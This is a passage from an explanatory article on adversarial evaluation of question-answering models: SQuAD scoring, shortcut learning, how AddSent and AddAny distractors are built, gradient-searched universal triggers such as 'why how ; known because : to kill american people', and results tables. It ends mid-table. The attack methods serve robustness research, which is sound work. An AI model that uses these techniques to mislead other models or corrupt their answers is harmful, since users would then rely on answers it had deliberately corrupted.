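# Adversarial evaluation of reading-comprehension models: distractor sentences, rule-based swaps and how easily models detect them

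## Reading-comprehension tests and the shortcuts that pass them

In a reading-comprehension test, a model receives a passage and a question about it, and the examiner compares its answer with a reference answer. Researchers in natural language processing use these tests to measure how well models handle written language. In adversarial evaluation, an experimenter alters the passage or the question so that a model relying on word matching fails but a careful reader still answers correctly. The approach entered the field in 2017, when the best system on the leading test scored 84.7 against a human score of 91.2 and some researchers doubted that the system understood much of what it read.

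That leading test was the Stanford Question Answering Dataset, which Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues (2016) introduced in *SQuAD*. They paid crowdworkers, people who do small online tasks for a fee, to read paragraphs from 536 Wikipedia articles, write up to five questions on each paragraph, and highlight the answers in the text. The instructions encouraged workers to use their own words, and the interface blocked copying from the paragraph. SQuAD 1.1 holds about 108,000 questions. Its task is extractive question answering, in which the model gets no list of options and must select a span, an unbroken run of words, from the passage. A 120-word paragraph contains 7,260 possible spans.

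In a copy hosted on Hugging Face, one item has a paragraph about Super Bowl 50, the American football final of the 2015 season. The question is "Which NFL team represented the AFC at Super Bowl 50?" The paragraph includes the words "(AFC) champion Denver Broncos defeated the National Football Conference (NFC) champion Carolina Panthers". All three reference answers are "Denver Broncos".

### Exact match and F1

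Two scores compare a predicted span with a reference. Before either comparison, the official script, which Hugging Face also hosts, converts both answers to lower case and strips out punctuation, extra spaces and the articles "a", "an" and "the". Exact match (EM) is 1 if the two strings are then identical and 0 otherwise. F1 measures how far their words overlap:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\text{shared words}}{\text{words in prediction}}, \quad \text{recall} = \frac{\text{shared words}}{\text{words in reference}}, \quad F_1 = \frac{2 \cdot \text{precision} \cdot \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

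If a model answers "Broncos", its EM is 0. The answer's one word is in the reference, so precision is 1. The reference has two words, so recall is 1/2 and F1 is 2/3. "The Denver Broncos" would score 1 on both EM and F1, and "Carolina Panthers" would score 0 on both. When a question has several references, the best match counts. The dataset score is the average over all questions, usually written as a percentage.

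F1 exists because people disagree about where an answer begins and ends. When Rajpurkar and colleagues scored one crowdworker's answers against the others', they got 77.0 EM and 86.8 F1, and most mismatches were like "monsoon trough" against "movement of the monsoon trough". But F1 measures overlap, not correctness. If the reference is "February 7, 2016", a model that picks "February 7, 2015" from elsewhere in the passage earns 2/3, the same as "Broncos" did. That matters for adversarial items that depend on a single changed number.

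### The models

The earliest systems in this literature are recurrent readers, neural networks that process text word by word and keep a running summary. The best known is BiDAF, described in *Bidirectional Attention Flow for Machine Comprehension* (2016). It adds attention, which matches parts of the question to parts of the passage and vice versa, and then scores every position as a possible start or end of the answer.

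Pre-trained encoders followed. In *BERT*, Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018) trained a network to fill in hidden words in about 3.3 billion words of books and Wikipedia, then trained it on questions and answers. A single BERT model reached 91.8 F1 on the SQuAD 1.1 test set, just above the human score of 91.2. RoBERTa has the same architecture as BERT but was pre-trained differently, and ELECTRA was pre-trained to spot words that another network had replaced. Large language models, the most recent kind, write an answer word by word instead of selecting a span from the passage. They usually receive the passage and question in a prompt, without training on SQuAD itself.

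### Matching words and types

A high score does not show how a model picks its answer spans. Weissenborn, Wiese and Seiffe (2017), in *Making Neural QA as Simple as Possible but not Simpler*, proposed that a crude rule would account for much of the success: choose a span of the type the question calls for, close to words from the question. Their example asks when building activity occurred on St. Kazimierz Church. The passage first says that building went on in many palaces and churches, then lists examples with dates, ending in "St. Kazimierz Church (1688-1692)". A reader would connect the two sentences, but a model following the rule could simply pick the date next to the church's name.

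The same rule answers the Super Bowl question. The answer to "Which NFL team" must be a team, the passage names two, and "AFC" is one word away from "Denver Broncos". A program can get this right without encoding what it means for a team to represent a conference.

Word overlap alone is a poor guide to the answer. Rajpurkar and colleagues built a baseline on it that scored 19.7 F1. Weissenborn and colleagues combined overlap with answer type in a simple model that mostly averages word representations, and it reached 56.2 on the development set, the portion of the data reserved for checking models during research. Their recurrent model, FastQA, did far better, though it was still much simpler than its rivals. Other systems used an elaborate layer to compare passage and question word by word. FastQA instead attached two numbers to each passage word, indicating whether that word, or one like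 it, appeared in the question. It scored 77.1 F1 on the test set, against BiDAF's 77.3. In a stripped-down version, adding just the yes-or-no marker for question words raised F1 from 58.2 to 71.8.

They also read through FastQA's answers by hand. The rule covered 44 of 50 correct answers and directly explained 35 of 55 errors. I think the errors are better evidence that FastQA relies on the rule, because a careful reader would give the same correct answers as the rule. Coverage of the correct answers shows only that the rule would have been enough to produce them.

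Both samples are small and come from one model. Weissenborn and colleagues extended the conclusion to other systems because those systems had similar scores, but that similarity is only suggestive evidence.

Later work measured the habit more directly. Shinoda, Sugawara and Aizawa (2022), in *Which Shortcut Solution Do Question Answering Models Prefer to Learn?*, gave three shortcuts exact definitions:

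- Answer position works when the answer is in the passage's first sentence.
- Word matching works when the answer is in the sentence that shares the longest run of words with the question.
- Type matching works when the passage contains only one named entity of the answer's type.

BERT and RoBERTa were trained on questions that could be solved by any of three shortcuts (position, word matching and type matching), then tested on questions that only one could solve. Both models did best when that shortcut was position. They had also learned some word and type matching, since they scored higher where either of those worked than where no shortcut did. Because the training sets were deliberately skewed, the experiment ranks the shortcuts by how easily a model learns them, but doesn't show how much a model trained on ordinary SQuAD relies on each.

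In *Can Out-of-Distribution Evaluations Uncover Reliance on Shortcuts?*, Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues (2025) tested ten SQuAD-trained models, five of them among the most downloaded on Hugging Face. For each shortcut, they split the SQuAD validation questions into those the shortcut could solve and those it could not, then measured the relative drop in exact-match accuracy from the first group to the second. When the answer was not close to the question's words, the drop ranged from about 4% for a large T5 model to nearly 12% for the smaller BERT. When the first entity of the right type was not the answer, it ranged from about 1% to 4%. These drops are modest, but this method can use only questions already in SQuAD. An experimenter who writes new material can add a plausible wrong answer that the shortcut would select.

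### Why a guaranteed answer rewards matching

Every SQuAD 1.1 question has its answer somewhere in the paragraph. *Know What You Don't Know* (Rajpurkar, Jia and Liang, 2018) identifies this guarantee as one reason models can pass the test with shortcuts, since they only need to select the span that seems most related to the question, without checking that the text supports it as the answer.

The arithmetic inside a model makes the point concrete. BERT computes the probability that the answer starts at word *i* as

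$$P_i = \frac{e^{S \cdot T_i}}{\sum_j e^{S \cdot T_j}}$$

where $T_i$ is the network's numerical representation of word *i* and $S$ is a list of numbers learned in training. The probabilities add up to 1 across the paragraph, whatever the paragraph contains. A span wins by scoring higher than its competitors, and no minimum level of support enters the calculation. If the passage contains no good answer, the least bad span still wins.

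Training on questions that always have an answer in the passage does little to discourage shortcuts when the passage contains few other plausible answers. *Why Machine Reading Comprehension Models Learn Shortcuts?* (2021) describes a "who" question whose answer is Beyonce, with one other person, Lisa, in the passage. If the sentence about Lisa is deleted, the word "who" is enough to find the answer, and training rewards a model that just looks for a person's name as much as one that checks the facts.

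Checking is still useful despite the guarantee. *Reduce, Reuse, Recycle* (2018) found that BiDAF learned to check how an answer relates to its subject only when the training data required it. SQuAD's paragraphs, which have several sentences around each answer, contained enough competing spans to overcome the problem on that paper's own challenge test. How much a model learns to check therefore depends on how often its training passages contain another plausible answer.

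### Abstaining

One remedy is to let the model abstain, that is, decline to answer because the passage does not give the answer. SQuAD 2.0, the 2018 version of the dataset, includes unanswerable questions for this purpose. A model then needs some way to weigh "no answer" against its best span. The BiDAF variant in *Zero-Shot Relation Extraction via Reading Comprehension* (2017) adds one learned score to the lists of start and end scores, so that "no answer" competes with the words of the passage for probability. BERT treats a special marker at the front of its input as the no-answer span, and answers only if

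$$s_{\text{best span}} > s_{\text{no answer}} + \tau$$

The number $\tau$ is a threshold. Other models abstain when their no-answer probability exceeds the threshold. If that probability is 0.4, the same model abstains with a threshold of 0.3 and answers with a threshold of 0.5. Rajpurkar and colleagues chose the threshold that gave each model its highest F1 on the development set. On an unanswerable question, abstaining earns 1 on both EM and F1, and any other response earns 0.

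*U-Net* (2018) reports that shifting its model's setting towards abstention raised F1 on unanswerable questions and lowered it on answerable ones. The best setting therefore depends on the mix of questions. A model that always abstains gets an overall score equal to the percentage of questions that are unanswerable, so a single overall score can hide the fact that a model is merely reluctant to answer.

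### Standard and adversarial accuracy

Jia and Liang (2017), in *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, put the harsher test into a formula. Write $p$ for a paragraph, $q$ for a question, $a$ for the reference answer and $f$ for the model. Let $v$ be the F1 score of the model's answer on one item. Standard accuracy is the average over a test set $D$:

$$\text{Acc}(f) = \frac{1}{|D|} \sum_{(p,q,a) \in D} v\big((p,q,a),\, f\big)$$

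An adversary $A$ is a procedure that takes an item, and optionally the model, and returns an altered item $(p', q', a')$. Adversarial accuracy is the average score on the altered items:

$$\text{Adv}(f) = \frac{1}{|D|} \sum_{(p,q,a) \in D} v\big(A(p,q,a,f),\, f\big)$$

A model has one standard accuracy on a test set, but its adversarial accuracy depends on the adversary. An adversary that can query the model may try several alterations and keep the most damaging one, so two adversarial scores are comparable only if the same procedure produced them.

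Jia and Liang set two conditions on the altered item. It must be valid, meaning that a person would still judge $a'$ the correct answer to $q'$ given $p'$. Otherwise an adversary could succeed by scrambling the paragraph until no reader could answer the question. The altered item must also be close to the original, because a lower score on an unrelated, harder item would not show anything about the model's grasp of the original.

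For the Super Bowl item, adding "The Carolina Panthers represented the AFC at Super Bowl 50" would violate the first condition, because the paragraph would support two answers. Adding "The Chicago Bears represented the NFC at Super Bowl 49" would not violate it, because the sentence, though false, leaves the Broncos as the only answer. The closeness requirement is vaguer, since Jia and Liang gave no measure of distance. In their main experiments, they left the question and answer unchanged and added text to the end of the paragraph.

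### Oversensitivity and overstability

Adversarial examples came from computer vision, where they expose a different fault. An attacker adds noise to a photograph, too faint for a person to see, and the classifier changes its label. The model is oversensitive, meaning it treats two equivalent inputs as different.

The closest equivalent in language would be a paraphrase, but paraphrases are hard to produce automatically because most edits to a sentence change its meaning. Jia and Liang took advantage of this by using edits that do change the meaning. For example, "Tadakatsu moved to the city of Chicago in 1881" differs from "Tesla moved to the city of Chicago in 1880" only in the name and the final digit, but it doesn't answer a question about where Tesla moved in 1880. A model that treats the two sentences as interchangeable shows overstability, meaning that it fails to respond to an edit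 that changes the meaning. Some later authors call this undersensitivity.

The effect of overstability depends on whether the experimenter edits the question or the passage. If the experimenter changes the question so that the passage no longer answers it, an overstable model keeps its old answer when it should abstain. If the experimenter adds a distractor sentence to the passage, one that resembles the question without answering it, the model may change its answer when it should not. It does so because it fails to tell the distractor from the sentence that answers the question, although the change looks like oversensitivity. AddSent, Jia and Liang's procedure for writing distractors, exploits this failure.

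## How a distractor sentence is built

AddSent turns the question into a statement about something else. Software carries out the first three steps, and crowdworkers carry out the fourth and last. Jia and Liang illustrate the procedure with the question "What ABC division handles domestic television distribution?"

The program starts by swapping words in the question. It replaces nouns and adjectives with their antonyms in WordNet, a database that links English words by meaning, so "domestic" becomes "foreign". Names and numbers rarely have antonyms, so the program replaces them using GloVe, which gives each word a list of 100 numbers computed from the contexts where the word occurs in Wikipedia. Words that occur in similar contexts have similar lists. The program takes the nearest word that is usually the same part of speech, so "ABC" becomes "NBC". If none of the 100 nearest words qualifies,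 it takes the nearest one. The result is "What NBC division handles foreign television distribution?" If the program cannot change any word, AddSent returns the original item.

A program like this needs many exceptions. TextFlint's *MRC Sample Class*, toolkit code that borrows heavily from Jia and Liang's, never alters words such as "many", "type", "war" and "bowl". This fits Jia and Liang's examples, where "Super Bowl" becomes "Champ Bowl". The code also makes fixed swaps, such as "US" for "UK" and "largest" for "smallest". It rejects a nearby word with the same stem as the original, since that would often be the same word with a different ending.

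Next, the program chooses a fake answer. Jia and Liang defined 26 answer types, mostly from the labels that standard language-analysis software gives to names and parts of speech, and wrote one fake answer for each. The correct answer to the ABC question is a proper noun that the software did not recognise as a person, place or organisation, and the fake answer for that type is "Central Park". In TextFlint's version of the list, a person becomes "Jeff Dean", a location "Chicago", an organisation "Stark Industries" and a plural noun "hamsters". If nothing else fits, the fake answer is "aliens". Because the list is fixed, a model trained on such sentences could learn to reject these answers. Jia and Liang tested this possibility with a variant called AddSentMod.

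About 50 hand-written rules, each matching a grammatical pattern, then combine the altered question and the fake answer into a statement. One rule turns "what/which [noun phrase] [verb phrase]?" into "The [noun phrase] of [answer] [verb phrase]", which gives "The NBC division of Central Park handles foreign television distribution." A person would find a television division of Central Park absurd, but the sentence has a proper noun where the answer should be and shares "division", "handles", "television" and "distribution" with the question.

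### The crowdworkers' part

The rules don't cover every question, and the software sometimes parses a question incorrectly, so many raw sentences are clumsy or ungrammatical. Five crowdworkers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk independently correct each raw sentence. Three other workers then remove any version that is ungrammatical or contradicts the correct answer. If they remove all five, AddSent returns the original item.

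The published test sentences are therefore partly human work, although people often describe AddSent as automatic. In one of Jia and Liang's examples, the question is "What is the name of the quarterback who was 38 in Super Bowl XXXIII?", where 38 is the player's age. The distractor reads "Quarterback Jeff Dean had jersey number 37 in Champ Bowl XXXIV." The swaps produced 37, "Champ" and "XXXIV", and Jeff Dean came from the list of fake answers. But "jersey number" is not in the question, and the rules mostly rearrange the question's own words. Presumably a worker added the phrase after reading "who was 37" as a reference to the number on the quarterback's shirt.

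Jia and Liang read 100 AddSent sentences and found that workers had made miscellaneous changes to seven of them. For the question "How does Kenya curb corruption?", the distractor was "Tanzania is curbing corruption", which contains no fake answer, and the model answered "corruption".

### Keeping the original answer correct

Because of the swaps, the distractor sentence isn't about who handles ABC's domestic distribution, so the paragraph still supports only the original answer. Without them, the third step would produce "The ABC division of Central Park handles domestic television distribution", which would give the question a second answer.

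Replacing a word with one close to it in GloVe works only if the two words differ in meaning, and closeness does not guarantee that. "ABC" and "NBC" are close because they are the same kind of thing, which is what a distractor needs. Synonyms and near-synonyms are close too, because they occur in similar contexts. In one item, the program replaced "Muslim" with "Islamic", and the resulting sentence still answered the question. TextFlint's check for shared stems would not have prevented this, since the two words have different stems.

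Such cases seem to be rare after the crowdworkers' filtering. Jia and Liang checked 100 randomly chosen items that an ensemble of BiDAF models (several copies whose predictions are combined) had answered correctly before the distractor was added and incorrectly afterwards. Only the "Muslim" sentence contradicted the correct answer. Seven others had minor grammar errors, as in "The Alaskan Archipelago are made up almost entirely of hamsters." The sample should overrepresent contradictory sentences, because it includes only items that fooled the ensemble, and a model that picks the fake answer from a contradictory sentence counts as fooled. One in 100 is therefore more likely to overstate the rate of contradiction than to understate it, though the sample is too small to estimate the rate precisely.

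Of the same 100 sentences, 75 changed the name of an entity, 33 replaced a word with its antonym, and 17 changed a number or date. The counts overlap because AddSent often changes several words. Extra swaps offer some protection, because if one swap only substitutes a synonym, another can still change what the sentence is about and keep the correct answer the same. They also make the sentence less like the question, and so less likely to fool a model that matches words.

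Leaving a question word out of the distractor weakens the attack more when the model relies on that word. *Did the Model Understand the Question?* (2018) tested this using attribution, which estimates how much each question word contributed to a model's answer. It tested QANet, which scored 84.6 F1 on SQuAD and, unlike BiDAF, does not process text word by word. Distractors fooled QANet on 508 of 1,000 AddSent items that it had answered correctly without them. Distractors that lacked a noun or adjective with high attribution failed 63% of the time, compared with 40% for the others.

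For "Who was Count of Melfi", the sentence "Jeff Dean was the mayor of Bracco" did not fool QANet, but "Jeff Dean was the mayor of Melfi" did. Neither sentence changes the correct answer, because a mayor is not a count. AddSent had replaced "Melfi", the one word that would have misled the model. *Did the Model Understand the Question?* gives five such repairs, but in three of them the new sentence also moved from the end of the paragraph to the beginning, so the restored word may not be the only reason those three worked. The percentages are better evidence, and they suggest that AddSent, whose swaps do not depend on the model, misses some of a model's weaknesses.

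Jia and Liang always put the distractor at the end of the paragraph, a choice they call somewhat arbitrary. At the beginning, it would take the place of the topic sentence. In the middle, it could separate a pronoun from the name it refers to, which might change the meaning of the original text.

### AddSent and AddOneSent

Once the crowdworkers have approved their versions, AddSent runs the model on each and keeps the one that produces the worst answer. This requires only a handful of the model's answers per question and no other access to the model. AddOneSent picks an approved version at random, so it requires no access to any model, and every model is tested on the same sentence.

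Scoring readers on the worst of several attempts also counts ordinary mistakes. If a reader slips at random on 5% of readings, the chance of at least one slip in five independent readings is $1 - 0.95^5$, or about 23%. Jia and Liang gave this as a reason to judge human readers by AddOneSent rather than AddSent, which counts the worst result. For models, AddSent measures how they do against an opponent with a few tries, while AddOneSent measures how they do against a typical distractor.

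Later users of the data do not always keep to this distinction. Roy Choudhury and Rajasingh (2026), in *Adversarial Question Answering Robustness*, tested ELECTRA models on AddSent. Their breakdown by question type covers 3,194 items, whereas Jia and Liang sampled 1,000 questions, so they appear to have counted each approved version as a separate item. If so, their score is an average over versions and is not comparable with Jia and Liang's worst-case score.

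### AddAny and AddCommon

AddAny drops the requirement that the added text be a sentence. It searches for any ten words that make the model fail on a particular item:

1. Fill ten positions with random words from a list of the 1,000 most frequent words in the Brown corpus, a standard collection of English text.
2. Go through the positions in random order. At each one, draw 20 common words at random and add all the words of the question to form a list of candidates.
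3. Try every candidate in that position while holding the other nine words fixed. Each time, ask the model how probable it considers each possible answer.
4. Keep the candidate that gives the lowest expected F1.
5. Stop as soon as the model's preferred answer has an F1 of 0. Otherwise continue for up to six passes through the positions. After three passes without success, start four more random strings and search them all in parallel.

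If $s$ is the added string, the quantity in step 4 is

$$\mathbb{E}[F_1] = \sum_{\hat a} P(\hat a \mid p + s, q)\, F_1(\hat a, a)$$

where the sum runs over all the answers $\hat a$ that the model could give. It lets the search register progress before the model's answer changes. Suppose the model gives the correct answer a probability of 0.9 and a completely wrong one 0.1. Expected F1 is 0.9. A word that shifts the probabilities to 0.7 and 0.3 lowers expected F1 to 0.7, although the model would still answer correctly. If the search could see only the final answer, both words would look equally useless.

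A whole search can take thousands of queries. A question of ten different words gives up to 30 candidates at each of ten positions, so one pass over one string takes about 300 queries. Jia and Liang used a sample of 1,000 development questions partly for this reason.

AddAny does not prevent the ten words from contradicting the correct answer. In practice they are gibberish containing many words from the question, and Jia and Liang found no contradiction in 100 randomly chosen failures of the BiDAF ensemble. They did not test people on AddAny, because the search requires far more queries than a person could answer. AddCommon is the same search with the question's words removed from the candidates. It tests whether a string can distract a model without deliberately repeating words from the question. Such strings do distract models, but less effectively.

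| Method | Text added | What it needs from the model |
|---|---|---|
| AddOneSent | A random approved sentence | Nothing |
| AddSent | The most damaging approved sentence | Its answer to each version |
| AddAny | Ten words, common or from the question | Probabilities for all answers, over many queries |
| AddCommon | Ten common words | The same as AddAny |

AddAny fits its strings closely to one model. Strings tuned to a single BiDAF model reduced its F1 to 4.8, but the BiDAF ensemble still scored 46.4 on them. AddSent's sentences transferred between models much better. This makes AddAny a poor source of test items for other models and suggests that much of what its search finds is specific to the model it queried.

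### Universal triggers

Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, looked for a single string that would mislead a model when added to the front of many different passages. They chose the wrong answer in advance, placed it inside the string, and searched for the words around it. Each type of question had its own string and target answer. The targets were arbitrary. For "why" questions, the target was "to kill american people", a phrase that never occurs in SQuAD.

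The search looks for the trigger $t$ with the lowest average loss over many passages and questions:

$$t^* = \arg\min_{t}\; \mathbb{E}_{(p,q)}\big[\mathcal{L}(\tilde a, f(t + p, q))\big]$$

Here $\tilde a$ is the target answer, and the loss $\mathcal{L}$ is low when the model gives high probability to that answer's first and last words. The search begins with "the" in every free position. It then uses the gradient, which shows how the loss would change if the numbers representing a word moved slightly in any direction. If $e_i$ is the current word's list of numbers, the most promising replacement $e'$ from the vocabulary $V$ is

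$$\arg\min_{e' \in V}\; (e' - e_i)^\top \nabla_{e_i} \mathcal{L}$$

This is only an estimate, but one gradient calculation ranks the whole vocabulary without running the model on every word. The program then tries the 20 highest-ranked words in the model, keeps the five best strings and moves on to the next position. AddAny has no such ranking and must test words drawn at random. The trigger search needs access to the model's internal numbers, but once it has found a string, anyone can paste that string into a passage without such access.

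Wallace and colleagues ran the search on a BiDAF model with 2,000 questions held out from the training data, and tested the results on the development set. They counted a success only if the model's answer matched the target exactly. The trigger for "why" questions was "why how ; known because : to kill american people."

| Question type | Target answer | Target alone | Target with associated words | Full trigger |
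|---|---|---|---|---|
| Why | to kill american people | 0.6% | 0.0% | 31.6% |
| Who | donald trump | 13.8% | 25.5% | 48.3% |
| When | january 2014 | 28.6% | 29.1% | 44.0% |
| Where | new york | 16.9% | 19.9% | 46.7% |

The column for the target alone shows that the surrounding words matter. Placing "january 2014" by itself at the front of a paragraph made the model give that answer to more than a quarter of the "when" questions. Adding the trigger words raised that share by another 15 points, and raised the share for the other question types by about 30 points or more.

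One possible explanation is that the trigger words are annotation artefacts, accidental regularities in the dataset. "Because" often comes just before the answer to a "why" question, so a model may have learned to choose whatever follows it. Wallace and colleagues found strong evidence of such artefacts in SNLI, a dataset in which a model judges whether one sentence follows from another. When the second sentence did follow, adding "nobody" to it cut one model's accuracy from 89.5% to 0.15%, and "nobody" was the word most strongly associated with the label "contradiction".

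To test the idea on SQuAD, they took the four words on either side of each correct answer and calculated how strongly each word $w$ was associated with each question type $c$:

$$\text{PMI}(w, c) = \log \frac{p(w, c)}{p(w)\,p(c)}$$

The value is high when a word appears near answers to that type of question more often than chance would predict. "Because" ranked first before answers to "why" questions, but some other trigger words ranked low or never appeared there. Wallace and colleagues then built 20 new strings for each question type by drawing at random from the ten most strongly associated words. The table shows the string that did best on average across their models. It beat the bare target by 12 points on "who" questions and by three points or less on "when" and "where" questions, and it failed completely on "why" questions. The team concluded that simple word associations could not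 fully explain the triggers.

That conclusion holds, but the test is weaker for "why" questions than the score of zero suggests. In the random arrangement, "because" came six words before the target answer, whereas in the trigger found by search, only a colon separated them. When Wallace and colleagues shuffled the words of the searched trigger, its success rate fell from 31.6% to an average of 1.7%, while a similar trigger for "where" questions fell only from 42.9% to 34.8%. So the model may well have learned that an answer comes right after "because", which a random arrangement would miss.

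The type of answer matters too. When Wallace and colleagues cut each question down to its question word, such as "who?" or "when?", the triggers succeeded every time on "who", "when" and "where" questions and 96% of the time on "why" questions. With nothing else to match, the model chose the planted answer over the names, dates and places in the real paragraph. On full questions, the other words evidently led it to answer from the paragraph more than half the time. The particular answer mattered less. Replacing the "why" target with "bomb in the classroom", without any new search, raised the success rate to 44.5%.

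The triggers also worked on models that were not used in the search, though unevenly. On a version of BiDAF with ELMo, a component that represents each word according to its context, the "why" trigger succeeded 49.7% of the time, more often than on the original model, but the "who" trigger succeeded only 4.2% of the time. Chen and Durrett (2020), in *Robust Question Answering Through Sub-part Alignment*, found that the triggers also lowered BERT's F1, by 16.8 points on "why" questions and by 8 to 9 points on the other types. Their figures count any damage to the answer, so they cannot be compared directly with Wallace and colleagues' success rates.

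### Later searches

A trigger that must work on every passage tends to work less well on each one. In *T3*, Wang, Pei and colleagues (2019) considered the triggers' success rates low and returned to writing one sentence per item, this time with gradients. For the question "Who ended the series in 1989?", their program starts, much as AddSent does, with a statement containing a chosen fake answer: "Donald Trump ended the series in 1989." It converts the statement into numbers, adjusts them until the model gives the fake answer, and converts them back into words using the original sentence's grammatical structure. The result is "Donald Trump ends a program on 1988."

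To avoid contradicting the paragraph, the program keeps searching until the new sentence has no words in common with the sentence that contains the correct answer. This is a simple automatic substitute for AddSent's human filter, but it has the same weakness as the GloVe swap, because a contradiction phrased entirely in synonyms would pass.

Arockiaraj, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers*, tried to make universal strings look less like noise by restricting the parts of speech the search could use and penalising improbable word sequences. They tested the strings on sentiment analysis of film reviews, not on reading comprehension.

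Rajeev, Ramamurthy and colleagues (2025), in *Cats Confuse Reasoning LLM*, found universal triggers for language models without using gradients. One language model rewrote mathematics problems, up to 20 times each, until a second one, DeepSeek V3, got them wrong. The researchers then tried the successful rewrites on DeepSeek R1, a stronger model that reasons step by step, and extracted three sentences that could be added to any problem. R1's error rate was 1.5% without these sentences and 4.5% when a problem counted as failed if any of the three misled the model. The sentence that the title refers to, a remark that cats sleep for most of their lives, did not change R1's error rate when used alone. The most effective sentence, "Could the answer possibly be around 175?", doubled it.

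Before choosing the three sentences, Rajeev and colleagues checked by hand the rewritten problems that had misled R1. Only 60% kept the original meaning, even though the rewriting model had received feedback at every attempt on whether the meaning had changed.

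## How far distractors lower scores, and which questions resist them

Jia and Liang drew 1,000 questions at random from the SQuAD development set and ran AddSent against sixteen published models. Average F1 fell from 75.4 to 36.4. They had developed the procedure on only four of the sixteen, the single and ensemble versions of BiDAF and of Match-LSTM, another recurrent reader. The other twelve served as a check, and each of them lost at least 27 points. These are some of the 2017 scores:

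| Model | Unaltered | AddSent | AddOneSent |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReasoNet, ensemble | 81.1 | 39.4 | 49.8 |
| BiDAF, ensemble | 80.0 | 34.2 | 46.9 |
| Mnemonic Reader, single | 78.5 | 46.6 | 56.0 |
| BiDAF, single | 75.5 | 34.3 | 45.7 |
| Match-LSTM, single | 71.4 | 27.3 | 39.0 |
| Dynamic Chunk Reader | 69.3 | 37.8 | 45.1 |
| Logistic regression (no neural network) | 50.4 | 23.2 | 30.4 |

Models that scored higher on unaltered questions did not always score higher under attack. The Dynamic Chunk Reader was almost 11 points behind the BiDAF ensemble on unaltered questions but almost 4 points ahead of it under AddSent. Combining several copies of BiDAF added 4.5 points on unaltered questions and nothing under AddSent, probably because all the copies had learned to favor text that repeats the question's words. Averaging their predictions cancels only the mistakes that differ from copy to copy.

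The Mnemonic Reader scored about six points higher than any other model. Jia and Liang suggested that a layer connecting distant parts of the paragraph helped it find all the evidence for the correct answer, which made it more confident in that answer than in the fake one. They did not test this by removing the layer.

They ran the word-by-word searches only on the four development models, since the searches need probabilities that some of the other models did not provide. Those four averaged 75.7 F1 on unaltered questions, 31.3 under AddSent, 46.1 under AddCommon and 6.7 under AddAny. Their average under AddOneSent was about 43, so one grammatical sentence, picked without consulting the model, lowered scores slightly more than ten common words picked with up to thousands of queries. Under AddCommon, ensembles scored 11 or 12 points higher than single models. A string of common words has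 to exploit the quirks of a particular model, which the other copies in an ensemble may not share.

The averages for AddSent include questions that it never altered, because it returns the original item when no distractor passes the crowdworkers' checks. Hugging Face's *Dataset Card for 'Adversarial Examples for SQuAD'* lists 1,787 rows for AddOneSent and describes a mixture of original and altered items. If each of the 1,000 originals appears once, 787 questions have a distractor and 213 do not. If the sixteen models scored their usual 75 or so on those 213, they averaged about 26 on the questions with a distractor, compared with 36 across all 1,000.

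### The human control

A fall this large would mean little if the distractors also misled people. Jia and Liang had three crowdworkers copy the answer out of each original and altered paragraph, then took the majority answer. People scored 92.6 F1 on the original paragraphs, 79.5 under AddSent and 89.2 under AddOneSent.

Human scores fell 13 points under AddSent, mostly because only the worst group's answer to each question counted. A new group of three people answered each version of a question, so the worst answer also reflects ordinary mistakes. The 3.4-point fall under AddOneSent is the better estimate of how much the distractors mislead people. The sixteen models lost about 29 points on average under AddOneSent.

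The wrong answers support this interpretation. Jia and Liang looked at questions that a person or model had answered correctly before AddSent and incorrectly afterwards. The wrong answer came from the added sentence in 27.3% of these cases for people and 96.6% for the four development models.

### What the models chose

The models' wrong answers were mostly about as long as correct ones, as one would expect if the models were picking the fake answer. BiDAF sometimes chose a much longer answer. In 5.0% of the single model's failures, the answer exceeded 29 words, the length of the longest answer in the development set. BiDAF picks the start and end of its answer independently, so it can place the start at the correct answer and the end in the distractor, and then return everything in between. This happened in 1.6% of the ensemble's failures. Match-LSTM has a similar design, but a fixed rule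 prevents it from giving very long answers.

It is harder to say which swaps lower scores the most. Jia and Liang found changed entity names in three-quarters of the failures they sorted by hand, but they did not count the swaps in questions the model got right. Entity swaps may be common among the failures simply because AddSent makes more of them than other swaps.

### Questions that resist distractors

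Models were more likely to answer correctly under AddSent if the question repeated a phrase from the paragraph word for word. Of the questions that the BiDAF ensemble still answered correctly, 41.5% shared a run of four words with the original paragraph, compared with 21.0% of those it got wrong. The distractor is built from an altered copy of the question, and swapping words often breaks up such a run. The original paragraph still contains the whole phrase, so a model that matches words may favor the right sentence. A correct answer under AddSent is therefore not in itself evidence of careful reading, because it can come from the same word matching that the attack is meant to expose.

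Short questions also gave some protection. Questions of eight words or fewer made up 32.7% of the ensemble's successes and 11.8% of its failures. AddSent changes at least one word, and in a short question that word may be most of the content. AddSent turned "Who was Count of Melfi" into the distractor "Jeff Dean was the mayor of Bracco", which shares only "was" and "of" with the question. In a long question, one or two swaps leave many words for the model to match.

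The 213 questions without a distractor complicate the second finding. Unless Jia and Liang left them out, any that the model answered correctly would count as successes. With an F1 of 34.2, the ensemble had at most 342 successes among the 1,000 questions. If it answered about two-thirds of the 213 exactly right, which is roughly BiDAF's usual rate, some 140 of those successes involved no attack. The program has fewer words to swap in short questions, so they may be overrepresented among the 213, which may explain part of their apparent protection. There is no such obvious reason for questions with exact phrase matches to go unaltered, so the finding about them looks more secure.

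### Transfer between models

Jia and Liang tested whether the sentences AddSent picks to mislead one model also mislead others. They took the altered items selected against each of the four development models and gave them to the other three. Match-LSTM scored 39.0 with random sentences, 32.7 with sentences selected against BiDAF and 27.3 with sentences selected against itself, so about half of the extra damage from selection carried over to a model with a different design. The pattern was similar for every other pair, and the borrowed sentences were never easier than random ones. Evidently, some distractors are more misleading than others for all of these models.

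AddAny's strings depended more on the model they were tuned to. Strings tuned to one design left models of the other design with an F1 between 48.8 and 60.9, compared with 12 or less for the target model. Strings tuned to an ensemble transferred better than strings tuned to a single model. Those tuned to the BiDAF ensemble lowered single BiDAF's F1 to 25.0, while those tuned to single BiDAF left the ensemble at 46.4. A string that works on an ensemble has to mislead several copies at once, which probably keeps the search from relying on weaknesses specific to one copy.

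### Later models trained without distractors

The test stayed in use as ordinary scores rose. None of the models in the next table were trained on distractors. "Base" and "large" are the two standard sizes of BERT and RoBERTa. The gap is ordinary F1 minus AddSent F1.

| Model | Year of AddSent score | Ordinary F1 | AddSent | Gap | AddOneSent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BiDAF, single | 2017 | 75.5 | 34.3 | 41.2 | 45.7 |
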